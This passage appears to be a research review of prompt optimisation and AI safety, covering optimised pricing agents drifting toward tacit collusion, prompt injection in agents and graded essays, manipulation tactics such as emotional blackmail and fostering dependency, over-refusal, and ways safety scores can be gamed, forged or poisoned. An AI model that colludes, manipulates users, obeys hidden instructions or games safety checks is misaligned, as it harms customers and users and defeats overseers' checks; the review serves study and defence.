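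Both agents had the same base prompt, which told them to maximise profit and explore a wide range of prices. The optimiser model, also GPT-5.2, could add instructions that both agents shared. Each round covered four markets and produced eight records, one per agent in each market. The optimiser model read the records one at a time and revised the instructions after each, making 24 revisions over three rounds. Tian allowed the instructions to include only general advice, without specific prices, and banned secret messages between the agents. The software kept every revision, so profit influenced the instructions only through the records that the optimiser model read.

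Tian describes the optimiser's goal as maximising aggregate profit. If that means the combined profit of both sellers, it is by definition highest at monopoly prices, so the objective directly favours collusion. The experiment is closer to a software supplier tuning one pricing prompt for competing shops than to an ordinary shop tuning its own. An ordinary shop would not have its rival's records or control its rival's instructions.

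### Profits became more even, not clearly higher

The agents priced above the competitive level before any optimisation, as earlier studies of language-model agents had found, so optimisation did not create the collusion. It also did not significantly change total profit in any round. However, the gap between each agent's profit and the profit it would earn at monopoly prices was smaller in round 3 than in round 0 (p = 0.0303), and prices became steadier.

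A smaller distance does not necessarily mean customers pay more. Suppose two sellers have no costs and each sells 12 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price) units. The competitive price is 4 and the monopoly price is 6. In this example, distance is the average absolute gap between a seller's profit and its monopoly profit of 36.

| Prices of A and B | Profit of A | Profit of B | Total profit | Average distance |
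|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 (competitive) | 32 | 32 | 64 | 4 |
| 4.5 and 6 | 40.5 | 27 | 67.5 | 6.75 |
| 4.5 and 4.5 | 33.75 | 33.75 | 67.5 | 2.25 |
| 6 and 6 (monopoly) | 36 | 36 | 72 | 0 |

If B cuts its price from 6 to 4.5 to match A, total profit stays the same and the distance falls by two thirds, but customers are better off. Tian's result could likewise come mostly from a more even division of the same profit. Tian fairly describes the distance as a measure of coordination quality, but it is a poor measure of harm.

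The statistical evidence is also modest. If Tian compared each of the three later rounds with round 0 on both measures, there were six tests. With no real effect, six independent tests would produce at least one p-value this low about 17% of the time. That figure is only a guide, because the tests share round 0 and so are not fully independent. Each round yields only eight final profits, and the two from the same market depend on each other. Tian appears to have run the whole optimisation once, so the result may partly reflect a lucky series of revisions.

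Tian then tried the final instructions in four held-out markets with different demand. The graphs show steady prices, similar to those in the training markets, but Tian reports no statistical test for the held-out markets. The instructions seem to work beyond the markets they came from, which is unsurprising because they contain no specific prices.

A more informative experiment would optimise one agent's instructions for that agent's profit alone, while its rival kept the original prompt. If prices still rose, an ordinary profit objective would be enough to cause the harm.

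### The revised instructions look like ordinary business advice

In round 1, the optimiser model wrote instructions for the agents to consider their price relative to their rival's, and to back off when a small price change caused a sudden loss of sales. In round 2, it added advice to "ratchet" prices upward when competitors raise theirs, keeping a stable discount or premium. In round 3, it wrote instructions to avoid matching the rival's price exactly, to avoid being the most expensive, and to stop experimenting sooner after finding a profitable position.

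Tian interprets these rules as tacit coordination. This is convincing for the advice to follow price rises, because two sellers who both do so can raise prices together. Less experimenting also means fewer sudden price cuts that might start a price war. But round 3 also recommends pricing clearly below the leader, and if both sellers tried to undercut each other, prices would fall, as they do under normal competition. The instructions could therefore push prices up or down, and reading them does not settle which effect is stronger.

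The prompts that Biddulph and Carroll studied usually stated the exploit explicitly, so an editor could often delete it. Tian's instructions contain no line about cheating customers, so a developer can learn less by reading them. Any harm comes from two agents following the same reasonable-looking advice in the same market. To detect it, a developer would have to simulate the market and compare prices with the competitive level.

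### Does tuning for accuracy weaken resistance to hidden instructions?

Agents that read emails and web pages are exposed to prompt injection. Boateng, Johnson and colleagues (2026) warn in *SAPO* that prompts optimised only for accuracy can become susceptible to adversarial inputs. There are few measurements of this, partly because, as *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) points out, tools such as DSPy and GEPA target task performance or cost rather than behaviour under attack. Research on prompt injection usually tests fixed prompts written by hand.

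The only direct measurement so far appears to be a small pilot in *Does DSPy prompt optimization weaken adversarial robustness?* (Ahamed, 2026). It used five office tasks, such as questions about a calendar or an inbox, and one malicious goal from AgentDojo, an ETH Zurich benchmark that tests agents under attack while they carry out tasks with tools. GPT-4o mini was both the agent and the judge during optimisation. The training tasks were roughly 100 synthetic questions that only required reading data. Ahamed compared the unoptimised agent with versions tuned by MIPROv2, GEPA and BootstrapFewShot, a DSPy method that adds successful runs to the prompt as examples.

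Ahamed first published results from one random seed, then repeated the experiment with two more. The table shows how often the agent resisted the harder of two attacks. The last column gives the averages as counts, assuming five tasks for each of the three seeds.

| Agent | Share of attacks resisted | Runs out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 0.800 | 12 |
| MIPROv2 | 0.733 | 11 |
| GEPA | 0.733 | 11 |
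| BootstrapFewShot | 0.600 | 9 |

All three optimised agents did worse than the unoptimised one, but for MIPROv2 and GEPA the difference is a single run. Even the gap between 12 and 9 is weak evidence. If optimisation had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 43% of the time, even if repeated runs of the same five tasks are treated as independent. Reliably detecting a real fall from 80% to 60% would take about 80 independent runs per agent, and detecting a fall from 80% to 73% would take more than 600.

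The ranking of the optimisers changed with the extra seeds. BootstrapFewShot came first in the original post but last in the three-seed average. *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, gives a reason to expect such reversals. In 72 optimisation runs with Claude Haiku, covering six methods and four tasks, 49% ended with a lower score than the model achieved without optimisation. One run per method is therefore weak evidence of which method is better or safer.

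The pilot's other main problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that the unoptimised agent completed none of its tasks. It often called the wrong tool or failed to extract the answer. An agent that never opens the right email cannot obey the instructions hidden in it, so some of the unoptimised agent's resistance was probably incompetence. Optimisation may have made the agent more capable without making it more likely to obey hidden instructions that it reads. A fairer comparison would start from a handwritten prompt that already works and count only the runs in which the agent read the hidden instructions.

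On the easier attack, BootstrapFewShot raised task completion from 0% to 60% while the agent still resisted every attack, and this result held across the seeds. Optimising for accuracy evidently does not always reduce security.

Ahamed co-founded VEZRAN, which builds AI for cybersecurity, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. However, Ahamed put the correction at the top of the post, released the data and called the findings a hypothesis worth testing on a larger scale. The planned follow-up would use about 20 tasks from each of AgentDojo's four suites, with three seeds and four attacks, which should be enough to detect a drop of 20 points.

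Larger studies of related questions suggest that the concern is reasonable. In Mao and colleagues' experiments on agents that write their own skills, learning improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 of 21 combinations of agent and method, but it also increased the share of malicious tasks completed in 17 of them. A developer who ranked the methods by usefulness alone would miss this increase. The training data included malicious tasks, though, so the objective was not the only possible cause.

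*Survival of the Safest* (2024) found that optimisers with a single performance objective often did poorly on security, but that APE, one of the earliest, did well. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) reports a safety score of 0.569 when the search optimised only accuracy and 0.781 when safety was part of the objective. When the metric leaves out safety, how safe the resulting prompts are therefore depends on other things, such as the search method and the models involved.

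### The same pressure affects target models differently

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the target model can matter. Models advised simulated users on subjects such as purchases, career choices and emotional problems in four-turn conversations. A GPT-4o judge scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies and rated how well the user kept an independent judgement.

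They then repeated the 1,000 scenarios on DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 with two kinds of added instruction. The first kind gave the model a goal, such as steering the user towards an option, prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent. The second instructed the model to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. The table shows how DeepSeek's average scores changed.

| Strategy | With added goal pressure | With guidance to respect autonomy |
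|---|---|---|
| Making the user dependent | +0.70 | −1.41 |
| Emotional blackmail | +0.36 | −1.03 |
| Fabricating facts | −0.47 | −0.60 |
| Faking authority | −0.23 | −0.43 |

Goal pressure moved DeepSeek towards emotional tactics and away from false claims, and its users became less able to resist. With GPT-5.4, users' resistance hardly changed under either instruction, although scores for some individual strategies did. Yue and colleagues plausibly suggest that stronger alignment training explains this, but they did not test it.

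The baseline prompt already gave the model a "hidden KPI" to pursue and a description of the user's weaknesses, so the figures show only the effect of adding more pressure. This may be why the guidance changed DeepSeek's emotional tactics more than the added goals did. GPT-4o simulated the users and was instructed to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the assistant targeted a weakness. The judge's scores correlated only moderately with human scores (0.459). These problems make the exact effect sizes unreliable, but they affect both target models, so the difference between the two is more credible.

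No optimisation loop wrote these instructions. The harm is explicit in a goal such as making users dependent but not in one such as prolonging the conversation, and a company might well choose conversation length as a metric. A loop using that metric could select prompts that make users dependent because those users stay longer. It would probably find such prompts more easily with DeepSeek as the target model than with GPT-5.4.

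The guidance to respect autonomy suggests that a safety instruction in the prompt could be a simple protection. Shao and colleagues propose a similar instruction for coding agents, in the step that combines several answers. But a loop that scores only profit or conversation length doesn't reward keeping such an instruction, and will tend to drop it if it lowers the score. The instruction is safer in a part of the prompt that the optimiser model cannot edit, like the base prompt of Tian's pricing agents, although the optimised text could still contradict it.

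## Writing safety into the objective

Developers can make an optimisation loop more likely to keep safety instructions by scoring prompts for safety too. Each prompt then has two scores, so the developer needs a rule for choosing between prompts.

Let A(p) be the accuracy of prompt p and S(p) its safety score, both between 0 and 1. A weighted sum gives safety a weight w and looks for the prompt with the highest total:

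$$\max_p \; (1-w)\,A(p) + w\,S(p)$$

A minimum rules out every prompt whose safety score is below a limit s and picks the most accurate of the rest:

$$\max_p \; A(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(p) \ge s$$

*Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) calls the prompt selected under such a rule the "best feasible prompt". The remaining option is to compute a Pareto frontier over accuracy and safety and let a person choose from it.

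Mukherjee and Tanjim point out that GEPA's frontier runs over tasks rather than objectives. Adding safety tasks to the validation set has a limited effect because GEPA picks its final prompt by average score. If 10 of 100 validation tasks test safety, GEPA is in effect picking that prompt by a weighted sum in which safety has a weight of 0.1.

### An invented example with two prompts

In a made-up example, prompt A scores 0.90 on accuracy and 0.70 on safety, while prompt B scores 0.80 on accuracy and 0.95 on safety.

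| Rule | Prompt A | Prompt B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety weight 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.83 | A |
| Safety weight 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.875 | B |
| Minimum safety 0.90 | Fails | Passes | B |
| Minimum safety 0.70 | Passes | Passes | A, for its accuracy |
| Pareto frontier | Stays | Stays | Up to a person |

The totals are 0.90 − 0.20w for A and 0.80 + 0.15w for B, so B scores higher once the safety weight w exceeds about 0.29. Requiring a safety score of at least 0.90 selects B regardless of the weight.

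The prompts and their scores are the same in every row, so whoever sets the weight or the minimum decides which prompt is selected. Someone could get the less safe prompt selected by changing the weight from 0.5 to 0.2 in a settings file, without forging any scores.

The rules also differ in which compromises they can select. Another prompt, C, with an accuracy of 0.84 and a safety score of 0.82, would be on the frontier. A minimum of 0.80 would select it, but no weight would, because A or B would always have a higher total.

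### Weighted sums in two experiments

*Survival of the Safest*, published in October 2024, is an early example of using a weighted sum. Its optimiser model revises prompts for one goal until they stop improving, then for the other, and finally combines pairs of prompts. A separate model, MD-Judge, measured security by assessing the target model's answers to 150 harmful requests from the public collection SALAD-Bench.

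On a spelling task, putting all the weight on accuracy produced a prompt with 0.71 accuracy and a security score of 0.44. Equal weights lowered accuracy to 0.61 and raised the security score to 0.933. (The text defines the weights the other way round, but the numbers fit only this reading.) The runner-up under equal weights had 0.64 accuracy and a security score of 0.900. Its weighted total was only 0.0015 lower, and it would have come first if the security weight had been 0.47 instead of 0.50. On a sentiment task, all three weightings produced the same scores, so the weight matters only when the goals conflict.

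Nobody tried to manipulate MD-Judge in these experiments. The security scores may also overstate how secure the prompts are. The published sentiment prompt tells the model to return only a label, so the model may label a harmful request "negative". That is fine for a classifier, but it is little evidence that an assistant would be secure when it has to answer open questions.

*AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a weighted sum, but it improves the attacks along with the defence. In its setting, a language model grades student essays, and some students add hidden instructions to get full marks. One loop improves these instructions while another improves a prompt that detects them. The loops alternate, each optimising against the other's best result so far. The defence score gives equal weight to the share of attacks detected and the share of harmless essays let through.

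A GPT model wrote the training essays. For the final test, Liu and colleagues used real coursework, with 143 essays containing injections that had won full marks and 100 essays without injections. Over eight rounds, the average detection rate across three runs rose from 8% to 84%. The share of harmless essays that passed fell from 99% to either 88% or 89%, as the paper's tables differ.

The detection rate is good, but the false alarms would be a serious problem in a real course. If 10 of 1,000 essays contained hidden instructions, the final prompt would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag about 109 honest ones. Equal weights don't reflect how rare attacks are. The final prompt also tells the model to report an attack whenever the intent is ambiguous, which probably caused some of the false alarms.

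The attacker in AEGIS could change the essays but not their labels or the defence score, so the experiment tests manipulation of the inputs and not of the metric. AEGIS's safety test is more independent than the one in *Survival of the Safest*, because students wrote the test attacks and the optimisation loop had never used them. The result also depends on the target model. The final prompt, written for GPT-4.1-mini, detected 98% of attacks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15% with GPT-4.1-nano.

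### Little evidence yet for a frontier that includes safety

*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) extended GEPA's loop with a frontier over accuracy, prompt length and safety. The paper does not define the safety score or report its values, and nobody tried to manipulate it. The study therefore provides no evidence that the frontier made prompts safer.

Singh does report a result on pool size, the number of candidates that the optimiser model writes in each round. On hard arithmetic problems, average accuracy rose from 39.3% with three candidates to 55.6% with five, and the standard deviation between runs rose from 4.7 to 17.5 points. Singh suggests that three candidates are usually too similar for Pareto selection to have much effect. With only three runs for the larger pool, the gain is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be luck. The unoptimised prompt scored 62.4%, higher than either, which Singh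 attributes to overfitting on 30 training examples.

Frontiers also keep some useless prompts. When length is an objective, the shortest prompt always stays on the frontier, however bad its answers are. A prompt that makes the model refuse everything stays too, unless another prompt is equally safe and more useful. Whoever chooses from the frontier therefore has to read and test the candidates.

### Setting a minimum

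Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, object to frontiers for another reason: every prompt on one may fall short of what a developer requires. Their method sets a limit on each kind of failure and gives each limit its own weight λ, which changes during the search:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \beta\,(c - \tau)$$

Here c is the failure rate of the best current prompt, τ is the limit and β is a step size. The weight cannot fall below zero or rise above a cap. With the default step size of 4, a failure rate of 17% against a limit of 12% adds 0.2 to the weight, so the next round focuses more on reducing that failure.

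One experiment optimised a chatbot's accuracy on school mathematics under four limits. Every optimiser met the two concerning long answers and letter counting. The other two concerned safety and needless refusal, with 128 test requests for each. CAPO's two versions differ in how they pick parent prompts.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Harmful requests not refused (limit 5%) | Harmless requests refused (limit 12%) |
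|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 93.0% | 0.8% | 17.2% |
| APO, equal weights | 88.3% | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| GEPA, equal weights | 92.2% | 0.8% | 15.6% |
| MOPO, Pareto frontier | 89.1% | 1.6% | 13.3% |
| CAPO | 89.8% | 0% | 7.8% |
| CAPO, all parents eligible | 92.2% | 3.1% | 10.2% |

Only the two CAPO versions met every limit, though APO came close. APO's prompt had 16 refusals in 128, and the 12% limit allows 15.

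The safety limit hardly mattered here, because the starting prompt refused all but one of the harmful requests. The last prompt in the table failed to refuse four and still met the limit. A safety limit can therefore allow a model to become less safe than it was at the start. Dong and colleagues also set their limits relative to the starting prompt's failure rates, so an unsafe starting prompt could lead to lax limits.

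Meeting a limit on a small sample is also weak evidence that a prompt will meet it on future requests. On a set of airline tasks, CAPO scored 104.9 for excess tool use, just under the limit of 105, with a standard error of about 9.

In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) optimise prompts that turn a language model into a guardrail, a filter that blocks or passes each input. They aim to pass as many harmless inputs as possible while missing at most a chosen share of attacks. For each candidate prompt, they use held-out attacks to calculate an upper confidence limit on the miss rate, and they reject the prompt if the limit exceeds the chosen share.

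The calculation has to become stricter as the number of candidates grows, since one of many may pass by luck. If a prompt misses none of m attacks, its upper limit is

$$1 - \left(\frac{\delta}{N}\right)^{1/m}$$

where N is the number of candidates and δ is the accepted chance of a wrong certificate. With 20 candidates and δ = 0.10, as in their experiments, certifying a miss rate of at most 10% takes at least 51 attacks, and the prompt must block them all. Certifying 1% takes 528.

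One procedure, CPS, generates a fixed pool of candidates and then certifies them. Another, CRISP, uses limited feedback from certification to write better candidates. The table shows results for both on hidden instructions in documents, with GPT-4o mini as the guardrail.

| Prompt | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 60% | 90% |
| GEPA | 33% | 90% |
| CRISP, limit 30% | 20% | 86% |
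| CRISP, limit 20% | 11% | 86% |
| CRISP, limit 10% | 2% | 58% |
| CPS, limit 10% | 6% | 84% |

CPS met the strictest limit while passing 84% of harmless inputs, far more than CRISP passed under the same limit. Most of CRISP's wrongful rejections therefore came from its search, not from the limit itself. In four of twelve settings, however, CPS found no prompt that it could certify. It then returned nothing, which is safer than returning the least bad candidate.

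### Can the safety score be gamed?

A safety score has the same weaknesses as any other metric. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) uses the term "safety hacking" for an output that passes a learned safety check but is unsafe. The paper studies the selection of answers, not prompts, but a prompt optimiser that raises a judge's safety score could find the judge's mistakes in the same way.

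An attacker can also forge the score. In the invented example, suppose the safety score is the share of 150 test requests handled safely. To make prompt A win, the attacker would need to change 23 of its verdicts from unsafe to safe under equal weights, or 30 under a minimum of 0.90. The minimum is slightly harder to beat, but neither rule protects against an attacker who controls the whole score.

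None of these studies tested a deliberate attack on the safety score. Dong and colleagues came closest by adding random noise to the measured costs that adjust the weights. In two of three customer-service settings, the resulting prompts broke at least one limit at every noise level tried. Those limits covered tool use and transfers to human staff rather than safety. Errors chosen by an attacker would probably do more damage than random ones.

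*SafeCtrl-RL* (2026) adjusts prompts during a conversation using a weighted reward and a hard safety threshold, for example 0.8, that overrides the reward. It concludes that the system cannot trade safety for quality, but this holds only below the threshold and only if the safety score is accurate.

The best available reply to the objection is an independent safety test after optimisation, with requests and a judge that the loop has never used. Jawad and colleagues ran a demanding version of this test, in which an attacker could try up to 100 variants of each attack. GEPA's prompt eventually let through 80% of the attacks, while the CRISP prompt with the 10% limit let through at most 7%. The CRISP prompt also blocked 42% of harmless inputs, so part of its resistance may come from blocking so much. The certificate does not cover repeated attempts or a change in the kinds of attack.

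### The cost of needless refusal

If a safety score counts only harmful answers, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. *Survival of the Safest* counts a stock refusal as a success in its security instructions and does not test for needless refusals. Its accuracy score partly protects against this problem, since a model that refused ordinary tasks would get them wrong, but that score would not reveal refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the same problem in training a model's weights, where aggressive safety tuning can make the model refuse harmless requests.

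Developers can respond by scoring both kinds of error. CAPO's test includes harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to "kill a Linux process". Mukherjee and Tanjim build the balance into the safety score itself:

$$S = 0.5 \times \text{refusal of unsafe requests} + 0.5 \times \text{compliance with harmless ones}$$

Many of their requests are unsafe only for a particular user. Buying tequila is harmless for most adults but not for someone with hepatitis, so a prompt cannot score well by reacting to certain words. A model that refused everything would score 0.5, and so would one that never refused. Their accuracy-only search reached 0.569, which is barely better than either, while the search that included safety reached 0.781, a real improvement.

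However, a false-refusal measure gives an attacker another target. If an attacker added harmful requests to the set labelled harmless, every correct refusal of them would count as a mistake, and the measure would reward the loop for removing the instructions that caused those refusals.
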